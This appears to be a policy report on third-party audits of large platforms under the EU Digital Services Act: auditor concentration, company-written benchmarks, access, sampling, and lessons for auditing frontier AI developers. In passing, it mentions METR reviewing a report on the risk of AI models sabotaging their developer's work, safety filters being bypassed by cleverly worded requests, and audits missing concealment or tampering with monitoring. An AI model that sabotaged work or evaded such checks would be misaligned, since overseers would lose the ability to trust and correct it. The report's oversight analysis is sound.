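KPMG's comparison of the 2025 reports does not name the auditors, but other sources identify most of them. All the first-round services except X and AliExpress kept their auditor. Google, for example, reappointed EY for all five of its services. Shein, one of the newcomers, published an audit report by Deloitte.

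| Auditor | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Shopping, Apple's App Store, Pinterest, Snapchat | The same ten |
| Deloitte | Bing, LinkedIn, Booking.com, Zalando | The same four, and Shein |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok | Amazon, TikTok |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | Wikipedia |
| FTI Consulting | X | – |
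| BDO | – | X |
| Not identified | – | AliExpress, Pornhub, Stripchat, XVideos |

EY, Deloitte and KPMG therefore did at least 17 of the 23 audits published in 2025, or 74%. If they also did the four in the last row, they did 91%. The only confirmed newcomer is BDO, an international accounting network smaller than the Big Four. The 2026 round is still too incomplete for a similar count.

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US guidelines from 2023 class any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The first round of platform audits scores almost twice that:

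52.6² + 21.1² + 15.8² + 5.3² + 5.3² ≈ 3,520

Counting by service somewhat overstates the concentration, because Google chose one auditor for five services. The 19 services belonged to only 13 corporate groups. EY audited five of these groups, and Deloitte and KPMG audited three each. Calculated by client, the concentration index is about 2,660.

Financial auditing is also concentrated. In 2018, Britain's competition authority found that the Big Four audited 97% of the country's 350 largest listed companies. The audit firm Mazars (2023) warned the Commission that the market for platform audits might become just as concentrated, and asked it to monitor the market once platforms had chosen their first auditors. Financial auditors have far more potential clients and long-settled standards, yet a few firms still dominate the largest audits, so the novelty of platform audits can't fully explain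 why so few firms do them.

### What keeps other firms out

An auditor needs people with the skills to interpret a statute, test software and weigh evidence to a professional standard. The European Commission also mentions expertise in fundamental rights and the spread of illegal content. Accounting firms have more experience with assurance than with content moderation, and the reverse tends to be true of researchers who study platforms.

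Broughton Micova and Calef (2023), two researchers at the University of East Anglia, predicted in *Feedback on draft EU Delegated Regulation Ares (2023) 3171302* that the cost of acquiring such varied expertise would keep most firms out. However, the rules let a company accept academic work or scientific publications as evidence of expertise. Smaller firms have also assembled teams. In its report on X, FTI Consulting (2024) lists an information systems executive and a forensic accountant who used to be an auditor.

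**Consulting work.** The large accounting firms also sell consulting, so the 12-month rule on related services could easily make one or two of them ineligible to audit a given platform. Mazars asked the Commission to list the forbidden services in a binding article, so that firms would know in advance whether they could bid, but the Commission left its examples in the preamble. PwC may have done no first-round audits because it preferred to sell advice, but that is a guess. No platform has said publicly that it lost its preferred auditor because of consulting work.

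If an auditor concludes that a platform complied and the Commission later finds a breach, the auditor's reputation suffers and someone might sue. The DSA Observatory believes this worry explains the industry group's advice to withhold conclusions on duties under investigation. The group gives a different reason: the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Mazars didn't mention lawsuits either, but it did not want auditors to have to define the audit criteria. Fear of liability seems to have affected what auditors conclude more than whether they take the work. EY and KPMG both withheld conclusions on platforms under investigation in 2024, and both did audits again in 2025.

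The cost of the audits isn't public, but invented figures can show how fixed costs could deter firms with few clients. Suppose a firm spends €2 million building a team and developing methods, then makes €400,000 on each audit. It would break even after five audits. EY would have done so in the first round, but a firm with one client and one audit a year would need five years, and could lose that client after the first.

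The timetable makes this worse. The Commission designated the first 19 services on the same day in April 2023, so all the auditors had to finish at about the same time in August 2024. A small firm could not do one audit after another with the same staff. EY completed all five of its Google reports for the following round on 27 August 2025.

The workload is also growing. According to KPMG, the code on disinformation alone adds 44 commitments and 128 measures for the companies that signed it. Gjorgjiev and colleagues expect new rules on researchers' data access to widen the 2026 audits further.

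The first round covered only 13 corporate groups, so a few groups' choices of auditor largely determined which firms got the work. Google and Meta accounted for seven of EY's ten audits. Adding services brings in new clients slowly, because a new service may belong to an existing client. WhatsApp, one of the four services that the Commission added in 2026, belongs to Meta.

Clients can also disappear, as Stripchat did when it lost its designation in 2025. Brandstätter (2025), in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*, reports that Stripchat's operator still went to court to have the original designation annulled. A firm that had built up a team for that one audit would have had to find other work for the team.

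The small number of clients is the best documented of these causes, since anyone can count them. The evidence on liability is the weakest.

### Has any firm refused?

It is well established that few firms do these audits, but not that other firms are unwilling to do them. No platform is known to have looked for an auditor and failed to find one, and no firm is known to have publicly turned a platform down.

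Two reports, on Temu and XNXX, were missing in December 2025. KPMG gives no reason, but the Commission had designated both services only in mid-2024, so the reports were not necessarily late, and their absence does not show that either service failed to find an auditor.

XNXX's owner had probably found an auditor already. MLex's *Adult site XNXX designated as very large online platform* (2024) names the owner as Web Group Czech Republic, the company behind XVideos, and XVideos did publish an audit report in 2025.

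It is harder to tell whether Temu had an auditor. The European Commission (2026) fined Temu in May 2026 over its assessment of the risks from illegal products. The evidence the Commission listed includes Temu's own risk assessments, its answers to official questions and a mystery shopping exercise, but no audit report. This doesn't show that Temu had no auditor, because the list is not exhaustive and the Commission had already reached its preliminary findings in July 2025, before the audit was due.

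Mazars welcomed the Act in 2023 and said it was ready to help implement it, which is slight evidence that firms are willing to do the audits. It did none in the first round, and outsiders don't know whether it bid for any. If it did, the platforms' preference for the largest firms may matter more than any shortage of willing firms.

### Consortia and subcontractors

The Commission foresaw that one firm might lack some of the necessary skills. Under the delegated regulation, a platform can hire several auditors for different duties or a consortium for the whole audit, and an auditor can subcontract. Team members can pool their expertise, so an accounting firm could test the complaints process while a university group examined the recommendation algorithm. The report must specify who was responsible for each part.

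Broughton Micova and Calef hoped that platforms would hire different auditors for different areas of risk, which would let specialists and non-profits enter the market. So far this does not seem to have happened. Each of the 19 first-round audits had a single lead firm. Some of those firms may have used subcontractors, but no consortium of specialists has emerged to compete with them.

One reason may be that each member of a team must still pass the independence test separately. If each organisation has an 80% chance of being eligible to audit a given platform, the chance that all four members of a team are eligible is only 0.8⁴, or 41%. The platform must check every member, and its staff must answer questions from several organisations instead of one. A platform that can hire EY for the whole audit has little reason to take on this extra work.

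### Who could audit frontier AI developers

Most of METR's and Apollo Research's work with frontier developers has been on models, but some of it comes close to a governance audit. In 2025, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and saw material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested models before release. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but it is part of the government and developers cannot hire it as an auditor.

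METR and Apollo each had a few dozen employees in 2025, while the audit firm EY had about 400,000. If auditing each of the twelve companies with safety frameworks took ten people half a year, the audits would need 60 people working full-time for a year. METR and Apollo could not supply that many without giving up most of their research.

So far, accounting firms have done only related work. OpenAI and Anthropic both have reports on their security controls under SOC 2, a US standard that only licensed accounting firms can audit against. Schellman, a compliance firm with roots in accounting, certified Anthropic's AI management system in 2025, and the Big Four have begun to sell assurance for AI products. None of these firms appears to have published an audit of whether a frontier developer follows its safety framework. However, OpenAI will have to hire an auditor under the Digital Services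 Act, because ChatGPT is now a designated search engine. That audit will cover the Act's platform duties, but it will give an audit firm experience inside a frontier developer, with a legal right to the data it needs.

An AI law could make better use of a small supply of auditors by staggering the deadlines. If all twelve developers had six-month audits at the same time, they would need twelve teams of ten, or 120 people. If half of the audits ran from January to June and the other half from July to December, six teams could do them all. Small organisations could then build experience on one developer after another instead of competing for staff in the same few months.

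The law should also do more than allow consortia, since hardly any have formed to audit platforms even though the DSA allows them. A public body that assigns auditors could assemble the teams, pairing an accounting firm to trace records and decisions with a specialist evaluator to judge the safety tests. It could assign each team several developers to audit, so that a new entrant could recover its costs without winning each client separately.

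Mazars suggested that platform audits require only "limited" assurance in the first year and reasonable assurance from the second. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work and reports only whether it came across signs of a breach. The Commission rejected this for platforms, but it would suit frontier AI, where auditors have even less experience. The law should fix the date on which reasonable assurance becomes mandatory, or the weaker standard could become permanent.

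Some developers may still fail to find a qualified auditor. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already makes an exception for developers who cannot find qualified outside evaluators for their models. A law with a similar exception for audits should require the developer to publish which organisations it approached, what terms it offered and why each one declined. Regulators could then tell a real shortage of auditors from a half-hearted search, which nobody can do for the platform audits.

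## What the auditors measure compliance against

The Digital Services Act often doesn't set the numerical thresholds an auditor would need. Platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" and "diligent" manner and suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. They must not show advertising based on profiling to people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. These terms have to be turned into tests that a platform can pass or fail, and in EY's audits of Google's and Meta's services, the platforms largely did this themselves.

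### From the company's benchmark to the audit criterion

Under Article 5(1)(a) of the delegated regulation, the company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance. Under Article 10(2)(a), the auditor then uses that information to define the audit criteria for each duty. In recital 22, the European Commission explains that the auditor should design its methods without influence from the company, but adds that it should base the criteria on the company's benchmarks, which makes that independence hard to achieve.

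An auditor who finds a benchmark too lax can say so in the report, but this has little effect on the grade. Under recital 16, if the company meets its own benchmark and the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the conclusion is "positive with comments". Suppose a platform defined "timely" as within 30 days and always replied by day 29. On a literal reading of the recital, the auditor would conclude that the platform complied and add a comment that 30 days is too long.

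In Recital 24, by contrast, the Commission accepts that some duties need "contextual interpretations by the auditing organisation", and uses the protection of minors as its example. For that duty, the auditor should understand what measures would be appropriate and proportionate on the particular service, and assess whether any age checks work. The Commission evidently expected auditors to use some judgement of their own, but it did not explain what they should do when that judgement conflicts with the company's benchmark.

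### What EY did at Facebook and YouTube

Holznagel examined EY's 2024 audit of Facebook. For each duty, EY copied the text of the Act into the report as the audit criterion. Where Meta had its own definition of a term, EY added it under the label "Management's definition". EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no place where EY explained what a duty required or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

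The reports at least make some of these definitions public for the first time. The one on minors comes from *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), which compares four first-round audits. The last one comes from EY's report on YouTube.

| Service | Duty | Company's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Decide complaints in a "timely" manner | Within 72 hours |
| Facebook | Suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content | Seven infringements in a year lead to a 24-hour regional block |
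| Facebook | Show no profile-based ads to users known "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | The age the user has stated |
| YouTube | Let users communicate "rapidly" with the platform | The required steps do not hinder sending the message |

These definitions vary a lot in quality. An auditor can test the 72-hour definition, and many people would find it reasonable. The threshold of seven infringements is just as precise, but it lets someone post six manifestly illegal items a year without a suspension, and Holznagel considers it surprisingly lenient. YouTube's definition of "rapidly" contains no measure of time.

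The definition of "reasonable certainty" probably does the most to protect Meta. Under it, a 12-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult, so EY could reach a positive conclusion without asking how many children lie about their age. Meta has stopped showing any advertisements to users it identifies as minors, which goes further than the Act requires but doesn't protect children who claim to be adults.

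A company's choice of benchmark can decide the audit result even when everyone agrees on the facts. In its report on YouTube, EY generally tolerated an error rate of up to 5%. Suppose a platform decides 60% of complaints within 24 hours, 90% within 48 and 97% within 72. With that tolerance, the platform fails if "timely" means within 24 or 48 hours, but passes if it means within 72, because only 3% of its decisions are late. EY warns in general terms that different but acceptable benchmarks can produce materially different measurements.

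Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions in its audit showed full compliance. Readers who see only that figure can't tell that some of those conclusions rest on definitions Meta wrote.

An auditor without its own view of the law may also overlook a problem. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but campaigners complained that the apps did not remember the user's choice. EY did not mention this, and Holznagel suspects that it never considered whether Article 38 requires platforms to remember the choice. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued.

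### Different yardsticks for the same duty

The Act also requires platforms to let users change how the recommendation system works for them. Solarova and colleagues compared four audit reports and found that the auditors tested this duty in three ways. At YouTube, EY changed the settings and checked that the recommendations changed. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, asked whether the settings had worked throughout the audited period and could not get enough evidence to tell. TikTok therefore got a worse result than the others, perhaps only because its auditor applied the hardest test. The audit firm alone does not explain the differences, since EY used two of the three tests.

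An auditor can set its own benchmark, as FTI Consulting did in its 2024 audit of X. The Act requires terms of service in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". According to Holznagel, FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and disclosed the scores it expected. Anyone can repeat such a test, but it covers only part of the duty. Readability formulas typically use sentence and word length, and a short sentence of short words can still be ambiguous. Holznagel does not treat FTI as a model, because it too failed to set out its criteria systematically. Readers can still infer some of them from its reasoning.

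#### Pornhub and Stripchat

Auditors have disagreed most visibly about Article 28(1), which requires platforms to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors. KPMG found no consistent approach to testing this duty. Its percentages for 2025 correspond to positive conclusions for 11 of 21 platforms, positive conclusions with comments for 5, negative conclusions for 2 and no conclusion for 3.

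Pornhub and Stripchat got opposite results. Pornhub refuses to verify every visitor's age, arguing that site-wide checks would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Biometric Update's *With age verification law back on in France, Aylo blocks Pornhub again* reports that Aylo, Pornhub's owner, wants age checks on phones and computers instead of on each website. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected Pornhub's reasoning in the 2026 audit and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, so FTI appears to have audited Pornhub in 2025 as well. Stripchat, a site for live sex shows, received the only fully positive audit report of 2025, from an auditor that KPMG's comparison does not name.

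The Commission's investigation suggests that Stripchat did not protect children better than Pornhub. The Commission opened proceedings against both sites, along with XVideos and XNXX, in May 2025. In March 2026, applying the same standard to each, it preliminarily found that all four had breached their duties to minors. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying* that the Commission had the same two main objections to all four, one of which was that they had not assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough.

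The findings are preliminary, and the Commission used guidelines that did not exist when Stripchat's auditor had to finish. But Pornhub's auditor did not have them for its first audit either, and it still reached a negative conclusion. The Commission designated both sites in December 2023, so they were subject to the same law and timetable.

FTI's record also suggests that the standard depends on the audit firm. FTI faulted X on the same duty in 2024, but BDO, the next auditor, did not. The contrast between the two pornography sites therefore most likely arose because their auditors expected different things of them.

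Stripchat lost its designation in 2025 and no longer needs a yearly audit, so no second audit will settle the matter. The site must still protect minors, as Lacourt (2025) explains in *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*, but it now answers to the regulator in Cyprus.

### Should auditors interpret the law?

Holznagel thinks auditors have to interpret the Act themselves. Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the Act, and an auditor who adopts the company's definitions is assessing compliance with the company's reading of it. He concedes that the delegated regulation's passage on benchmarks is ambiguous, but he thinks it can only mean that auditor and company should use compatible metrics. The hierarchy of EU law supports him, since a delegated regulation can supplement the Act but cannot replace the duty the Act imposes.

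He also expects auditors to disagree, as courts of first instance do, and considers this an advantage. Companies, auditors, regulators and researchers would each say what they think a term like "diligent" requires, and over time their views would converge.

The auditors hold that the company should interpret the law first, and that the regulator and the courts have the final say. EY's report on YouTube makes Google responsible for legal interpretations and benchmarks, and states that professional standards prohibit an auditor from developing its own criteria. This rule is sensible, because an auditor that sets its own criteria can produce whatever result it likes, and a company can hardly prepare for criteria it has never seen. A company that followed its auditor's reading of the law might also find that the Commission reads it differently.

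But EY's own method doesn't avoid interpretation. EY explains that it assessed each of Google's definitions and had three options:

- It could accept the definition as reasonable.
- It could accept the definition and recommend an improvement.
- It could find the definition insufficient, and then either conclude that YouTube had not met the duty or decline to conclude.

EY needs some idea of what the law requires to call a definition reasonable. It also needs one to apply the professional standard it used, which requires criteria to be complete and free from bias. EY therefore interprets the law each time it accepts a definition, but readers see only the result. Auditors could explain in a sentence or two why they think 72 hours is soon enough, which would be a small change from current practice.

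Holznagel is right about what the Act requires, but his argument that disagreement is useful holds only if companies cannot choose the auditor with the most lenient interpretation, a condition he does not discuss. X's change from FTI to BDO shows how easily a company could do this, whatever X's actual motive. For disagreement to help, auditors must also publish their reasons, so that others can tell which interpretation is better.

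### What official guidance changes

The dispute matters much less once the regulator says what a term means. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on how platforms should protect minors recommend age verification for pornography sites and reject self-declaration, in which users state their own age. The guidelines are not binding, but SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026) reports that the Commission measured the four pornography sites against them.

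Under Article 10 of the delegated regulation, guidance of this kind can also give rise to the "reasonable doubts" that oblige an auditor to change its methods. A platform that still relies on the age its users enter now has to explain to its auditor why that is adequate despite the Commission's guidance.

KPMG expected the guidelines to become the primary benchmark for this duty from the 2025/2026 audits onwards. The first reports from 2026 suggest that companies have adopted them. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the guidelines. Snapchat added new risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into crime, while Meta described the guidelines as "fully integrated" into its process. The auditor still has to verify Meta's claim, but it can check it against a text that Meta did not write.

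Guidance does not make everyone comply, as Pornhub's continued refusal shows. It also came late, in July 2025, when the first platforms had been under the duty for almost two years and the first round of audits was already complete.

### A safety framework as the yardstick

In a governance audit of a frontier AI developer, the company's safety framework would serve as the benchmarks, and its vague terms would give auditors much the same trouble. For example, a developer might promise to have "adequate" safeguards in place before it releases a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, without saying whether a filter must block 95% of dangerous requests or 99.9%. The promise means very little if the developer chooses that threshold after seeing its own test results.

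If a law required only that an AI developer follow its own framework, the developer could change its legal obligations by editing the framework. The benchmarks for platforms don't have this weakness. If Meta changed its deadline for deciding complaints from 72 hours to 30 days, the law would still require timely decisions, and the Commission could enforce that.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much an edit can change a developer's commitments. In the first version, from 2023, the company committed to pause training whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements for them. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the new text, the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without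 strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic may be right about this. It made the change openly and gave its reasons, and an auditor has no special expertise on whether a unilateral pause would help. But suppose Anthropic had continued training a model without the safeguards that the old policy required. An auditor would have had to record a serious breach in January 2026, but might have found the same conduct compliant in March. A review of compliance alone would show an improvement even though the company's conduct had not changed.

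Developers need to be able to amend their frameworks, because the science changes quickly and an outdated test can be worse than none. An AI law should therefore allow changes but limit their effect on the audit. The auditor should judge each decision against the version in force at the time, and a weaker version should not apply to models already in training. The auditor should also list every change made during the year and identify any conduct that complied only because of a change.

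The developer should have to give the auditor its definitions of vague terms before testing the model. The auditor should publish these definitions with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. If the auditor considers a definition too weak, its conclusion should be negative, because "positive with comments" would let the developer advertise that it passed.

A public body should settle the few most important terms, such as how well a safeguard against biological misuse has to work, before the first audits begin. The Commission explained how it expected platforms to protect children only after the first round of platform audits. Developers would also have less reason to weaken their frameworks if someone else set part of the standard they are audited against.

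## What auditors may see and what they test

Platform auditors have a legal right to almost any evidence they want. They have used this right cautiously, especially when auditing the algorithms that decide what people see.

### The right of access

Under Article 5(2) of the delegated regulation, a company must promptly give its auditor all the data necessary for the audit, including personal data. The auditor also gets access to documents, internal procedures, IT systems, test environments, staff, premises and subcontractors. According to recital 13, the company may have to lend the auditor engineers who can operate a test environment, or provide a secure room for interviews. If a contractor moderates content, the company should also help the auditor obtain the contractor's decisions, training material and guidance.

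Auditors owe the company confidentiality, but Article 37 requires that this not adversely affect the audit (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). A platform would therefore struggle to justify withholding data as a trade secret.

A test environment is a copy of the platform's software in which the auditor can experiment without affecting users. The copy might behave differently from the live service, by accident or by design. The regulation therefore treats an error in the test environment as a misstatement, like a false figure in a document.

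### When an auditor has to run tests

Article 10(5) requires auditors to analyse compliance with every duty, including where algorithms are involved, but to test it only where they have "reasonable doubts" or consider a test necessary. In an analysis, the auditor draws conclusions from information such as logs and design documents. A test is a measurement, an experiment or another practical check. Suppose a platform offers a feed that is meant to ignore the user's history. An auditor could analyse the feed by reading how the engineers designed it, or test it by creating two accounts with different histories and comparing their feeds.

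Under Article 10(4), reasonable doubts can come from the auditor's own scepticism, for example about weak controls. They can also come from outside, particularly Commission guidance or reports by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators. A crisis or other event during the audit also counts if it requires the company to take extra action.

This trigger is partly circular, because an auditor who has read only the company's documents has little chance to find a reason to doubt them. Holznagel thinks auditors of recommendation systems should have had doubts anyway, given what researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have reported about those systems. He would also count the opening of a Commission investigation as a reason for doubt, whereas several auditors treated it as a reason to give no conclusion.

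In recital 30 of the preamble, the Commission goes further and writes that audits of algorithms should include tests, such as reproducing the company's accuracy figures, collecting data from the live service, or trying to make the system fail. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty, so auditors can treat these tests as optional.

Under Recital 25, an auditor of an application built on a large language model should first assess whether the company's controls are appropriate, and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. If the controls are weak or inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods, including tests in simulated environments. This recital will presumably guide the first audit of ChatGPT. Starting with the controls is sensible for many duties, but it works less well for language models. An auditor can't tell from a safety filter's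 documentation whether a cleverly worded request would get past it, so someone has to test such requests.

### No assurance on algorithms

In its first report on YouTube, EY stated that it gave no opinion or assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of the service's algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other reports, in KPMG's report on TikTok and in Deloitte's on LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel calls this a white flag and argues that suspecting such problems is a reason to investigate them.

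EY may only have meant that a positive conclusion on one duty is not an assurance about the whole system, since it also wrote that it had examined the algorithms as far as it needed to for evidence of compliance. That limit is reasonable for the duty to publish the main parameters of a recommendation system, where EY inspected YouTube's documentation and code and found that the parameters matched the published ones. It is much less reasonable for the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, because the design of the recommendation system may itself be the risk that the company has to reduce.

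The tests auditors did report were often small. Platforms must confirm receipt when someone reports illegal content. EY checked this at Facebook by inspecting a submission and seeing that an automatic confirmation followed. Holznagel notes that readers do not learn whether auditors tried different interfaces, inputs or dummy accounts.

Holznagel contrasts this with Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017, which required large social networks to remove manifestly illegal posts, usually within 24 hours. Under that law, testers sent platforms large numbers of reports and watched how they responded. This can reveal problems that a sample from the platform's own database would miss. If a platform loses some reports before recording them, its database does not show the loss, but a tester who sends 500 reports and gets 450 answers knows that 50 are missing. Holznagel found no sign of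 such broad testing in the first audits.

### Samples of 25

Auditors can rarely check everything, so Article 12 lets them use samples. A sample must represent the audited period and, where appropriate, take account of changes to the service, personalisation, and the concerns of groups such as minors.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared how companies and auditors described their sampling in the first risk assessments and audit reports. EY gave the most detail. It typically drew 25 items from a population of more than 250. From smaller populations it drew 10%, with a minimum of five. If it found an exception in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more items. KPMG sampled at random and took more items where it saw a higher risk. Deloitte mentioned mathematical models for choosing the sample size but did not name them.

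The precision of a random sample depends mostly on its own size, so 25 items are about as informative when drawn from a million as from a thousand. A sample of 25 is small, though, and if 5% of all items are faulty, it has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of containing no faulty items. Even a sample with no faults is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 11%.

Under the formula that financial auditors use, a detection risk of 28% keeps audit risk at 5% only if the chance that a breach occurs and gets past the company's controls is 18% or less. EY would already need good reason to think such a breach is unlikely. It may be unlikely in an automated process that treats every item alike.

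Personalisation makes a representative sample much harder to draw. A financial auditor can sample from a fixed list of transactions, but a recommendation system produces a different feed for each user, and the feed changes as the user clicks. If a fault affects only teenagers who use the service in a particular language, and they make up 4% of users, a random sample of 25 users has a 36% chance of including none of them.

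The auditor could use a stratified sample, dividing users into groups and sampling from each. Sampling 25 users for each of the EU's 24 official languages would require 600 users, before accounting for age or country. Sekwenz and colleagues warn that with too many groups, each becomes too small to interpret.

Samples of posts raise further problems. A reply that looks harmless on its own can be illegal when read with the antisemitic posts before it. A sample of public posts leaves out everything the platform has removed, so an auditor cannot use it to find wrongful deletions. Posts also disappear over time. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research on Twitter by Pfeffer and others, who found that the share of posts still available fell by about 2% a month.

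They propose "legal content analysis" to make judgements about posts more consistent. For each risk, experts write a codebook that lists, for example, the legal provisions a post might violate. At least two people classify every post independently, and a supervisory team settles disagreements. The auditor also measures how far the classifiers agreed beyond chance, for example with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

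κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement matters because most posts are legal. Suppose two people each classify 90% of posts as legal and agree on 90% of posts. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of posts. Kappa is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Readers can't currently find out how subjective an auditor's judgements were. A published kappa would show them, but Sekwenz and colleagues have not tried the method in an audit. It would also be expensive, since auditors would need people who know the laws and languages of many EU countries.

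### Checking published figures

Zornetta studied how the auditors of all 19 first-round services verified the figures platforms publish about their content moderation. Most auditors read documentation, interviewed staff and compared samples of the published information with internal data.

Auditors' access to internal data is of little use if the company has not kept the necessary records. At Zalando, Deloitte applied the company's own counting methods to its internal data and got different numbers from the published ones. No outsider could have found this discrepancy without access to the data. At Booking.com, Deloitte could not rely on the company's records, and found errors in the reported number of government orders. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the processes and systems behind its figures, and Deloitte could not find another way to verify the figures.

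Platforms must also send the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public EU database. Zornetta found that few auditors systematically compared the published reports with this database, although this would be an obvious way to look for inconsistencies.

She concludes that platforms' figures remain unreliable even when the law requires them. Her own table is less damning, since 12 of the 19 services fully complied with the basic reporting duty. But the results differ sharply by auditor:

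| Auditor | Services audited | Less than full compliance with the basic reporting duty, or no conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 4 | 3 |
| EY | 10 | 3 |
| KPMG | 3 | 0 |
| FTI Consulting | 1 | 1 |
| Holistic AI | 1 | 0 |

Deloitte's clients may have had worse records, or Deloitte may have looked harder. The numbers are too small to tell. But a positive conclusion can be wrong. Zornetta mentions that FTI, relying on its review of X's internal processes, found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, although the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary finding.

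### Simulated users

Solarova and colleagues think auditors need different methods for auditing algorithms. They coded the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for three duties: giving users control over recommendations, not profiling minors for advertising, and not using sensitive data to target advertisements. They found that auditors mostly checked how a system was set up and documented, and seldom observed what it did over time.

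For example, advertisers are not allowed to target people by profiling them on sensitive data such as their health. At YouTube, EY checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories. At Facebook and Instagram, EY cited a contract that made someone else responsible for the data in a campaign. At TikTok, KPMG tested a filter that blocks advertisements with forbidden keywords. An advertiser who targeted people with diabetes by their interest in sugar-free recipes could pass all three checks.

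One recommendation is to add "algorithmic auditing", in which automated accounts imitate users and record what the platform shows them. In the example given, some accounts pose as 14- to 17-year-olds and others as 18- to 25-year-olds with the same interests. The accounts watch videos for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the minors do not see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than the adults, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

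A compliant platform could fail the test if the auditor uses only a few accounts, because a real difference can then easily fail to reach statistical significance. An advertisement for make-up might also match the video on the screen instead of the user's profile. The auditor would need to calculate beforehand how many accounts are needed, and separate advertisements matched to the video from those matched to the profile.

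The paper designs the example study but does not carry it out. It acknowledges that scripted accounts behave unlike real people and that such studies are hard to replicate. It also relies on the public versions of the audit reports, so the auditors may have done more than those versions show. Because simulated users cannot show who approved a risky feature or ignored a warning, the paper proposes them as an addition to ordinary audits.

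### What METR saw at Anthropic

AI evaluators have mostly had to negotiate their access. METR had some of the deepest access so far for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster progress could leave less time to develop safeguards.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised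 by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing the details might speed up the trend METR was investigating. The redactions are also commercially convenient for Anthropic, and readers can't judge how much each motive mattered.

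METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but they must trust METR about the evidence it could not discuss. That trust may matter, because the report led many people to expect faster AI progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

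METR's access also allowed it to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to two.

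METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Testing the released models alone could not have settled whether they had, because the answer also depends on how the company works internally.

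### Tying assurance to access

Readers of an AI audit need to know how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, each describing the access an auditor would typically have and the problems the auditor could and could not expect to find.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor could find | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Use of several model versions, with some safety filters switched off; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
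| 2, moderate | Samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | The internals of all models; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
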